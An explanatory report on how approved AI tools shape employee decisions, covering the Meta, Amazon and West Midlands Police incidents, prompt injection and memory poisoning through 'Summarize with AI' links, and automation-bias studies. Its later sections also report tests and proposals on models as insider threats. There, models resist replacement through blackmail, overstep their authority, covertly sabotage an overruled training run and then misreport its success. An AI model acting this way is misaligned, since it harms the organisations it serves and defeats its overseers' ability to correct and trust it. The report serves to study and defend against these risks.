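# Security control frameworks and the influence of approved AI tools on employees

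## What is the risk when employees act on advice from an approved AI tool?

Many organisations now give their staff AI assistants, which answer questions and draft text, and AI agents, which can also use tools and take actions such as running a command or posting a message. An approved AI tool, or sanctioned tool, is an assistant or agent that the organisation has chosen, authorised and deployed. Employees ask these tools how to repair a server, which supplier to hire or who needs access to a folder, and they often do what the tool suggests. If the suggestion is bad, the harm comes through an employee who was authorised to act, and the organisation's records usually show only the employee's part in it.

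Meta had an incident of this sort in March 2026. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong, and when the employee followed it, the resulting change gave engineers access to systems containing company and user data that they had no permission to see. The Information, which first reported the incident using internal messages and an incident report, compared the tool to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. The access lasted nearly two hours, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, and Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data, and Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI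 sparked a security incident by acting without permission* cites a source who knew of no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. It also says that Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified issues, so the advice was probably not the whole cause.

Meta's defence was that a person could have done the same. Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026) quotes a report by The Verge, in which Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response", that a footer marked the response as automated, and that an engineer who knew better or ran other checks would have avoided the incident. Much of this is fair. Colleagues often post wrong answers on forums, and if one wrong answer can expose a company's data, the company has a permissions problem whoever wrote the answer.

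Still, the comparison with a human adviser is weaker than it looks. The Verge pointed out that a human might have tested the answer further before sharing it. A human adviser can also explain their advice afterwards, whereas a model's answer depends on the text it was working from at the time, and there is little to examine unless somebody saved that text. Posting to a forum without approval is also an action, if a small one. The public AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) lists Meta's agent as the implicated system, while Clayton's account puts the fault with the engineer. An organisation's choice between these descriptions greatly affects what it fixes next.

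### How the AI's part drops out of the record

Suppose an administrator's nightly backup keeps failing with a permissions error, and the administrator asks the company's assistant for help. The software around the model first assembles a context from the question, the company's standing instructions, perhaps some saved notes from earlier conversations, and search results from the internal wiki. The model then generates an answer, say a recommendation to give the backup account access to the entire file store. The administrator finds it plausible and makes the change in the access-management system. That system verifies the administrator's credentials and stores an audit record that correctly shows what happened, when, and under whose identity.

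When the administrator acts on the assistant's advice to change a permission, the access-management software receives a request from a logged-in human and has no field for where the idea came from. A transcript may survive in the assistant's history, but probably under a different session number and on a different deletion schedule, and nothing links it to the permission change. An investigator who traces the damage back will therefore reach the administrator but not the AI's advice.

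Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, describes this gap in *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*. Older forms of manipulation leave traces, such as a phishing email in an inbox or a fraudulent call in the phone logs. Zeltser argues that advice from an AI tool is rarely linked in any record to the action it influenced, "if it's recorded at all", so investigators will attribute AI-driven decisions to employees. The claim about "most enterprises" rests on professional experience rather than a survey, but it fits how business software works. Zeltser wants confirmation steps and clearer escalation as well as better logs. Meta's case was unusually easy to reconstruct because the advice was posted on a forum and labelled as AI-generated, whereas most advice reaches one person in a chat window.

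A British police case shows how far the origin of a claim can drift. In autumn 2025 West Midlands Police recommended that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv stay away from a match in Birmingham. A written report that the force gave to the city's safety advisory group cited an earlier match between the club and West Ham United, which never took place. Guildford (2026), a letter from the force's then chief constable to a parliamentary committee, traces the error step by step:

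- On 5 September an intelligence manager ran a search in Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and emailed the results to the operation's silver commander, who noted them in the operational plan.
- On 17 September the intelligence manager briefed the results to a meeting of senior officers.
- On 23 October the fictitious match appeared in the report for the advisory group.

The chief constable had twice told MPs that AI was not the source of the match, attributing it first to "social media scraping" and then to a Google search. But Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, reported to the Home Secretary that an interviewee had told the police inspectorate the match was "an AI hallucination". The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that the chief constable had not meant to mislead anyone, since nobody had told him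 about Copilot before he gave evidence.

This case is limited as evidence about approved tools for two reasons. The Home Affairs Committee took evidence from the force to suggest that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, which would give the people involved a reason to keep quiet about it. The advisory group also decided on the ban on 16 October, a week before it received the claim about the fictitious match in writing. But the way the AI output spread does not depend on either point. It went into an email, then a plan, then a briefing, and the head of the organisation could no longer say where it had come from.

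Organisations can also find that an AI tool contributed to an incident and later omit this from their account of the cause. Amazon's retail site had a series of outages around the start of March 2026. Amazon said publicly that in one of them an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The same statement calls the cause of that incident "unrelated to AI" and attributes it to user error, which Amazon's systems had allowed to spread further than it should have. It is hard to see how both descriptions can be complete. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document for a review meeting had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon disputes much of the coverage. Even by Amazon's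 own account, though, the label "user error" can be accurate and still leave out the AI tool's bad advice.

### Why the advice was bad

The audit record of the administrator's change would look the same whatever caused the tool's recommendation, but the possible causes differ greatly and need very different fixes.

The most ordinary cause is that the tool works as its makers built it but gets the answer wrong. Amazon's engineer got advice from an outdated page. The West Ham match was a hallucination, a fluent statement with no basis in fact. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), David Loker of the code-review firm CodeRabbit describes a near miss in which an assistant wrote code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the surrounding system. The code might have passed a quick review, and it would have taken down the firm's database.

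An outsider can also manipulate a tool that is otherwise working properly, usually through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model reads. Microsoft (2026) found companies using this method to promote themselves through links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking a button opens the user's own assistant with a request already filled in, both to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores that instruction, it can bias later answers on other subjects. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers identified 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. In their hypothetical example, a finance chief clicks one of these buttons and weeks later commits millions to a cloud supplier on the assistant's strong recommendation.

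Microsoft counted attempts, and their success varied by assistant and over time. The company could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had earlier reported in Copilot. The finance chief is hypothetical, but the example illustrates the problem of records well, because the finance chief clicked weeks before deciding on the contract and has forgotten the click.

Compromise of the model or its supply chain goes deeper than manipulation because the attacker alters the product itself. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes compromised third-party components and data poisoning, in which corrupted training data degrades or biases a model's decisions. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a low-risk tool connected to a procurement agent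 and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The scenarios are hypothetical and concern agents that act, but an attacker could use the same weaknesses just to make the agent recommend the wrong supplier. Some attacks are hard to classify as either manipulation or compromise. For example, a planted memory outlasts the conversation that planted it, much as a tampered component would, but the user can delete it.

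Misalignment may involve no attacker. A model is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developer or deployer did not intend. Taken literally, that definition includes every mistake, so it helps to distinguish misalignment from ordinary error by whether the model is competently doing something other than its job. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they cause reboots. It also warns of models that conceal vulnerabilities they discover instead of reporting them. An assistant that only gives advice could similarly recommend, with plausible reasons, that an administrator postpone the patches, or tell a reviewer that code is clean after finding a vulnerability in it.

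The Meta agent made an unapproved post that the engineer had not asked for. Headlines called the agent "rogue", which suggests misalignment. However, the bad advice in the post looks like an error, and nothing in the public accounts indicates that the agent was trying to expose data.

Telling these causes apart requires evidence of what the tool read, what it had stored, and which version of the model produced the answer. A stale wiki page needs correcting, while a planted instruction requires clearing the assistant's memory and finding out who else clicked. If the fault lies in the model, retraining the employee who got caught won't fix it, because others who ask a similar question may get similar advice.

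### Advice and action

Much recent writing on AI security concerns agents that do the damage themselves. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when it destroyed the live site and a database of several years' course data. Nolan traces this to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data and wrote that he had "over-relied" on the agent by letting it execute the changes from end to end. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's Kiro agent make changes to a system. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays an account that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", along with Amazon's reply that AI's involvement was a coincidence. According to Futurism's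 *Internal Saboteur*, employees said that the tools had operator-level permissions and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval.

When an agent acts, its own permissions limit the harm it can do. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore emphasizes least privilege, the rule that each account should have only the access its task requires. The agent's identity may also appear in the log, although the directorate cautions that a hijacked agent produces audit logs that "appear legitimate". When an employee acts on a tool's advice, the employee's permissions set the limit instead. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, said the agent at Meta needed no privileged access, only "a human to trust its output". Tighter permissions might have stopped the agent from posting its answer, but the answer would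 have been just as wrong if the engineer had read it and passed it on by hand.

Approval prompts fall between advice and autonomous action, since an agent proposes a command but runs it only after a human clicks "allow". OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, uses the category Human-Agent Trust Exploitation for cases in which polished explanations lead people to approve harmful actions. A sensible test is whether a person decides before the model's output takes effect. If so, the case counts as advice, even if the person approves it quickly.

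### What controls, taxonomies and audit records are for

Security teams mostly work from published documents, including control catalogues and threat taxonomies. A control catalogue is a list of security measures from which an organisation selects, such as SP 800-53 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the CIS Controls from the Center for Internet Security. A threat taxonomy classifies and names the ways in which someone can attack a system or a system can cause harm, so that different teams can recognise the same problem. For example, Microsoft filed the "Summarize with AI" links under "Memory Poisoning" in MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI. Audit records provide evidence that a control was working and of what happened when it failed. A catalogue becomes binding on a company only when a customer writes it into a contract, when the company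 seeks a certificate and an outside auditor checks its practice against the standard, or when a law or regulator requires it. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to manage AI risks within their established security frameworks instead of building a separate discipline. If a company takes this advice and its existing catalogue omits a threat, auditors are unlikely to ask about that threat.

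## How much do AI tools change what people decide at work?

An employee who follows a tool's advice might have done the same thing without it. A useful measure of influence is therefore the rate at which people make a given decision with the advice minus the rate at which they make it without.

In an invented example, a company has 400 access requests that a careful reviewer would refuse. It sends half of them, chosen at random, to reviewers whose assistant recommends approval, and the other half to reviewers with no assistant. The reviewers approve 60 of the 200 requests (30%) with the advice and 20 of the 200 (10%) without it, so the advice has an influence of 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. A complete log of the assistant's advice would contain 60 approvals that matched a recommendation. About 20 of those would have happened anyway, but no log could show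 which ones. Influence can also be negative. If the assistant had recommended refusal and approvals had dropped from 20 to 5, its influence on bad approvals would be minus 7.5 points.

Researchers often report other quantities that look similar. An acceptance rate counts how often people go along with advice, including when they already agreed with it. Some trials compare bad advice with good advice, so the difference includes the help that the good advice gave. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* reports a 2026 experiment on sorting security alerts and counts "decision reversals", in which a participant changed an initial judgement after reading the AI's explanation. This ties the change to a particular decision, but it can't measure the tool's influence on an employee who asks it before forming a judgement.

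### Experiments with wrong advice

Shaw and Nave's *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports three experiments with 1,372 people, including a comparison group without AI. Participants solved reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions determined whether it gave the correct answer or a confident wrong one. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 points higher than in the no-AI group when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People did not seem to notice the bad advice. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), their confidence rose even though roughly half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

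The same research shows why acceptance is a poor measure of influence. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that people accepted wrong answers 80% of the time. That is far more than the 15-point drop in accuracy, because many participants would have missed those puzzles anyway and some never consulted the chatbot. In the third experiment, with 450 people, half received 20-cent bonuses and were told immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost reports that the incentives and feedback raised rejection of faulty advice from 20% to 42%, which means participants still accepted more than half of it.

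The Next Web describes a later experiment that used a model chosen because it was usually wrong on the questions. Accuracy was 9% with the model and 27% without it, and only 3% of people with the model admitted that they didn't know, compared with 44% of those without it. Payment raised accuracy with the model to just 16%. The experiment answers only part of the objection that accepting a chatbot's answer is a sensible bet if chatbots are usually right, because people used to better chatbots may not have known how poor this one was.

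Puzzles are also very different from the work people do in their jobs. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may be weaker when people know the work and care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts doing tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find it among such experts had much weaker evidence for it.

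Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced professionals. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier test in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of cases correctly, down from 79.7%, and the most experienced group rated 45.5% correctly, down from 82.3%.

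Training in AI use did not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the doctors with error-free recommendations, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether doctors given the bad advice did worse than they would have done unaided, or by how much.

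These effects also occur with human advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes another earlier experiment, in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made people less accurate whichever label it carried. This supports Meta's argument that a colleague's wrong answer could have caused the same incident.

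Other recent results are milder. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports a 2026 pathology experiment in which AI improved overall performance and automation bias occurred about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though it seemed to make it more severe. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants identified something, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The cadets were less likely than the public to accept incorrect advice, but no more likely to follow correct advice.

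### Coding, hiring and security work

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two programming tasks each, one with GitHub Copilot and one without AI. The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the harder one was to let an application read a user's Gmail account with permission. The developers knew that the researchers would judge security as well as function. On the harder task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without. None of the solutions to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

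All solutions were insecure with or without Copilot, so the tool had no measured effect on the rate of insecure solutions. The Copilot results alone would have suggested that it leads every developer to write insecure code. Individual flaws were also about as common with Copilot as without it. On the easier task, 19 developers without Copilot and 18 with it used an outdated encryption standard or failed to specify a safe one.

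Twice as many developers produced a working program for the harder task when they had the tool, and every one of those programs had security flaws. Code that doesn't run is unlikely to reach customers, so a tool could increase the number of flaws in use even if it doesn't change the error rate.

Few developers noticed the security flaws. On the harder task, two of those with Copilot and five of those without said that their solution was insecure, which was not a statistically significant difference. Only two of the 44 deliberately raised security in their prompts. Copilot could have fixed some of the flaws if asked. When Mousavi and colleagues later told it to review saved work against security best practices, it corrected 13 of 14 cases of the encryption-standard flaw, although it missed several flaws in the harder task. Developers may have failed to check partly because checking takes effort.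 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

Hiring involves more discretion than coding, and the measured effect is larger. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between equally qualified candidates for 16 occupations, with simulated AI recommendations that favoured certain races. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates, according to the University of Washington (2025). With biased recommendations, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, according to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026). That is a shift of up to about 40 points from an even split. Because the researchers set the bias, the figure measures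 how far people will follow a biased tool, not how biased real tools are.

Security operations centres, where analysts sort alerts into real attacks and false alarms, now use similar assistants. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes one that gathers evidence from several systems and drafts the report, while the analyst makes the final decision. In the last four months of the study, experienced analysts could choose to use it, after being briefed to treat its output as decision support. Such an assistant can influence a decision without recommending anything, because it selects the evidence that the analyst sees. This influence would be hard to measure when use is voluntary, because analysts who like the assistant would use it more, and on the alerts they thought suitable. Any difference between alerts handled with and without it could therefore come from the analysts or the alerts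 rather than the assistant.

### Evidence from workplaces

In one confirmed case among Amazon's retail outages around the start of March 2026, an engineer followed bad AI advice. Roytburg reports four high-severity incidents in one week, including one that locked shoppers out of checkout and account information for six hours. Amazon says that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code, but it does not say which incident involved the tools. According to internal documents obtained by CNBC, the senior vice president in charge told staff that the company had not fully established "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to the most critical deployments.

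Even here, the influence of the advice is uncertain. Without the tool, the engineer might have searched the same outdated wiki and found the same page, or might have noticed the page's age, which a fluent summary can hide. Amazon's statement doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

The evidence on hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons covers only attempts at influence. The 50 prompts that Microsoft found came from more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one promoted a security vendor. Planting an instruction takes little skill because free software, promoted as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs", supplies the code for such buttons. Measuring the influence of these instructions would require knowing how many people clicked, how often the assistant stored the instruction, how much its later recommendations changed, and how much that changed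 what people bought. Microsoft gives security teams queries that find the clicks, but these search at most 30 days of data, so the record of a click like the hypothetical finance chief's could be gone before anyone questioned the contract.

Interviews can reveal behaviour that logs miss. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, mainly examined shadow AI, the use of AI tools that an organisation has not approved. The researchers interviewed 32 people, mostly senior managers and executives, at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. Interviewees at 26 of the 27 organisations described shadow AI as common. The incidents they reported mostly involved staff putting internal documents into public chatbots, a problem of leaked data rather than bad advice.

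The interviewees' comments on approved tools were mostly about unassessed features and uses. Suppliers switch on AI functions inside software the organisation has already approved, and one interviewee complained that they "change the model whenever they want". Staff also use approved tools on data they are entitled to see, but in ways nobody has assessed. In one example, an AI-generated analysis revealed a colleague's pay without breaking any access rule.

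Several interviewees worried that staff accept AI output uncritically, and one gave the reason as "that's what Copilot or ChatGPT said". Copilot was the most common approved tool at these organisations and ChatGPT the most common unapproved one, so the remark seems to cover both kinds of tool. But Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues treat uncritical acceptance as a risk of shadow AI, and it would be a stretch to count it as a finding about approved tools. The managers were also describing suspicions, with one asking, "Do they fully review it?" The researchers observed no major incidents.

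### The 66% figure

*Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* cites a survey that found 66% of respondents rely on AI output without checking its accuracy. The figure comes from University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). The survey began in November 2024 and covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

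The researchers asked employees who use AI how often, at work, they had "Relied on AI output without evaluating the information". In reply, 34% said never, 24% said rarely, and 42% said sometimes, often or very often. The 66% figure covers everyone who did not say never, including people who did this only once, so it is accurate to say that 66% "have relied" on AI output in this way, but "rely" would be too strong. The 42% is a better guide to regular behaviour, though it still includes "sometimes". "Evaluating the information" is also broader than checking whether it is accurate.

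The survey provides little evidence about approved tools in particular. The University of Melbourne and KPMG asked employees how they get the AI tools they use for work and allowed more than one answer; 70% said they used free public tools and 42% said their employer provided them. The published reliance figure does not separate these groups. Zeltser argues that employees have even less reason to question a tool their organisation chose. That is plausible, and the survey found that employees who trust AI more at work engage with it less critically, but it did not test whether approval itself makes people less critical.

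### When the advice is right

AI tools can also improve people's work and decisions. The chatbot that lowered participants' scores by 15 points when it was wrong raised them by 25 when it was right. Copilot doubled the number of developers who finished the harder task. In the survey, 58% of employees in organisations that use AI said it had improved the quality or accuracy of work and decisions, and 10% said it had reduced them, though such self-reports are weak evidence. Rejecting a correct warning about a suspicious payment also causes harm, and the West Point result suggests that excessive distrust can be more common than excessive trust. Wharton Executive Education says that deferring to AI may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

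Whether an AI tool improves decisions depends on how often it is right and what is at stake, as a rough calculation shows. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the tool is right. Using the figures from the first of Shaw and Nave's experiments, access to the tool improves average accuracy if 25*p* is greater than 15(1 − *p*), or when *p* exceeds 37.5%. Most tools that a company would consider buying should exceed that threshold. But the calculation treats every answer as equally important. If an answer that the tool spoils does ten times as much harm as an answer that it rescues does good, the threshold rises to about 86%. For permission changes and large payments, where one bad approval can outweigh months of saved time, a tool with a good average record could still do net harm.

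### The missing numbers

To estimate the harm in a real workplace, an organisation would need to know how often its tool gives harmful advice and how often employees follow that advice when they would otherwise have decided differently. The Amazon, Microsoft and CSIRO field evidence above includes neither figure. Suppose staff make 10,000 decisions a month with a tool's help, 1% of the advice is harmful, and harmful advice raises the rate of bad decisions by 20 percentage points. The tool then causes about 20 extra bad decisions a month. If only 0.1% of the advice is harmful, it causes about two. Both rates of harmful advice are invented for illustration.

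Laboratory results don't transfer easily to the workplace because researchers plant errors at rates that few companies would tolerate. The radiologists got wrong suggestions in 30% of cases, and the doctors given flawed advice got it in half of theirs. Errors that frequent can make people suspicious. Employees may stop checking a tool that is right for weeks at a time, so each error could influence them more at work than in the laboratory. It could also influence them less, since they know their own systems and have to live with the consequences.

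An organisation could estimate influence by withholding AI advice from a random sample of routine decisions and comparing the results. To find out how often the advice is harmful, it would have to keep the advice and have someone grade a sample. Even researchers can lose these records. Mousavi and colleagues could not retrieve the chat histories of six of their 44 developers, who had closed their Copilot sessions, so they had to recover the prompts from screen recordings.

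## Can an AI model be an insider threat?

Organisations trust an approved AI tool in some of the ways they trust an employee. They give it an account, let it read documents and expect it to serve their interests. Security teams call people in that position insiders, and have long-established measures against the harm they can do, such as background checks and monitoring of computer use. In a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, most companies counted AI agents as insiders too (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*). Trellix has a commercial interest in the answer, but if the label fits, organisations could extend their existing insider programmes to AI instead of creating new ones.

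### Access, harm and the word "person"

The U.S. Government's *National Insider Threat Policy* of 2012 covers federal agencies that handle classified information. It defines an insider as any person with authorised access to a government resource, including personnel, facilities, information, equipment, networks or systems. An insider threat is the threat that an insider will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security.

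A deployed model easily meets the access requirement once a company connects it to email, wiki and code, because someone in authority has granted that access. It can meet the harm requirement too, because the word "unwittingly" means nobody has to prove what the model knew or wanted. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the example of an employee who mistypes an address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor. An AI agent could make the same mistake.

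But a model is not a person. CISA also defines an insider as "any person". The eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, uses "cleared contractor personnel" in its rule for contractors with access to classified information. The 2012 policy lets agency heads extend its definition of an employee, but only to another "category of person".

These definitions cover the employee who takes a model's advice. The administrator who followed an assistant's advice about the backup account had authorised access and did harm unwittingly, and so counts as an insider threat under the ordinary reading. The rules therefore capture the incident but, like the audit record, attribute it entirely to the human.

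The one other place a model might fit in CISA's guidance is under "indirect" third-party threats, which it describes as flaws in systems that expose resources to threat actors. A supplier's model could count as a faulty product under this description, which fits a software bug but applies less well to a model that competently pursues the wrong goal.

CISA updated its main insider-threat guide on 9 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice* (2026) reports that the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) notes that the guide does not cover risks from the AI systems themselves, and quotes several security executives who think it should. Other bodies have identified these risks without calling the model an insider. OWASP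 has a Rogue Agents category, and in October 2026 three US agencies listed ten practices for handling rogue AI agent incidents, as Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

### Two proposals to treat models as insiders

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that the US government should close this gap. Most of them work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They reduce the definition to two conditions, authorised access and damaging action (intentional or not), and argue that AI models now meet both.

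Pistillo and colleagues draw their evidence of access from the US military. The Department of War has deployed models on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, which carry classified information. Its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users, and staff can use it to build agents that work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The evidence that models act harmfully comes mostly from research settings, where they have blackmailed people, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves. Pistillo and colleagues add that models also make mistakes, which could cause a "spill", the accidental release of protected information.

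They say that most of the relevant frameworks, though not all, refer to a person or to personnel. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, the web version of the memorandum, names section 951 of the 2017 defence authorisation act and a Defense Department instruction among those that say "person". For models in sensitive roles, the memorandum recommends at least three measures:

- testing each model adversarially in the circumstances of its actual use, to find out whether it can and will misuse its access;
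- monitoring it continuously, so that someone can report and block misaligned actions promptly;
- adding controls that would prevent harm even if the model evaded the tests and the monitoring.

It also wants agencies to decide in advance which behaviours would disqualify a model from access.

The recommendations are sensible even if one rejects the memorandum's claim that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from humans. A leaked document does the same damage whoever leaked it, but the causes of leaks and the effective defences against them can differ greatly between models and humans. The memorandum also suggests that models may pose the higher risk, because insider programmes already exist for humans. That would follow only if nothing else restrained the models, but a network's ordinary access controls also apply to software.

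Martin and Mercer (2025) had made a more tentative version of the proposal in *I'm Sorry Dave*. Paul Martin formerly ran the British government's centre for protective security, and Sarah Mercer researches AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and suggest replacing "person" with "entity". The change works well as a way of thinking, but it would need care as a legal amendment because the US contractor rule already uses "entity" to mean a company or other organisation.

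Martin and Mercer classify human insiders by whether they act deliberately, whether an outsider directs them, how well they hide, when they became a threat, and how much access they have. For AI, outside direction distinguishes prompt injection from misalignment. Timing distinguishes a model that arrived with a flaw from one that developed one later, perhaps because well-meaning developers kept modifying its instructions.

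Martin and Mercer want to borrow from personnel security, but they acknowledge that many of its practices have little empirical support and that practitioners still struggle to find reliable early signs of trouble in humans. Their examples of AI insiders are also thin, consisting of a robot that persuaded twelve others to leave their stations and three laboratory studies. They mainly want the two professions to start talking to each other, whereas Pistillo and colleagues want the government to adapt its measures urgently.

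### What models have done in tests

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known evidence that a model could behave like a malicious insider. It tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an agent that could read all the email at a fictional company and send messages without approval. The emails revealed that the company would replace Alex later that day and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, was having an affair, but nobody told the models to blackmail anyone. In the main version, the company was also abandoning the goal in Alex's instructions, which was to promote American interests.

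Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1, 15% for GPT-4o and 9% for Qwen3-235B. Llama 4 Maverick did not blackmail him until a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%. Anthropic also tested the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals separately, and found that either could be enough to cause misconduct, while the models showed none when both were absent. In another scenario, a competitor asked for a military contractor's confidential blueprints, and some models leaked them.

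These rates are a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave at work, because Anthropic built the scenario to leave no good alternative. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach. Anthropic reports that models generally preferred ethical options when they had them, and that it knew of no such misbehaviour in a real deployment at the time. Still, safety training did not reliably stop models in the experiments from harming the organisation they worked for.

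*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the blackmail tests. But newer models have failed in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI company. When it objected to an experiment that would alter another model, the project lead overruled it and restricted its right to post. Gemini then planted a file of zeros where the training software would find it, so the run finished normally but changed nothing. It reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the lead asked direct questions about the run.

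Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did so in a combined 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work without authorisation in 13 of 20 runs but told the team each time.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures. They were searching for failures, and they refined this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Twenty runs is also a small sample, and by their statistical method, a model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output mentioned that it might be in a test, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

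In another of their scenarios, it is unclear whom an insider should be loyal to. GPT-5.5, running on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing a company, helped the founder mislead investors and removed a $35,000 payment to the founder from a spreadsheet. In a different run, it leaked the facts to the lawyer handling the closure and warned investors, although the founder had told it to stop. Pistillo and colleagues list whistleblowing among the behaviours that could amount to an insider leak, though the investors would probably have preferred to be warned.

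Simulated misconduct does not establish that deployed models behave this way, and the real incidents so far only partly resemble insider threats. Lynch and colleagues cite an agent built with OpenClaw that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, draws lessons from OpenAI's accidental intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In both cases the agents harmed outsiders, whereas an insider harms the organisation that granted the access.

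### Running an insider programme on a model

Vetting changes the most, because the 2012 policy draws on background investigations, foreign travel, financial disclosures and polygraph results, none of which exists for a model. Martin and Mercer suggest treating a model card, in which a developer describes a model and its test results, as a kind of CV. They also imagine a body such as the UK AI Security Institute keeping something like criminal records for AI systems.

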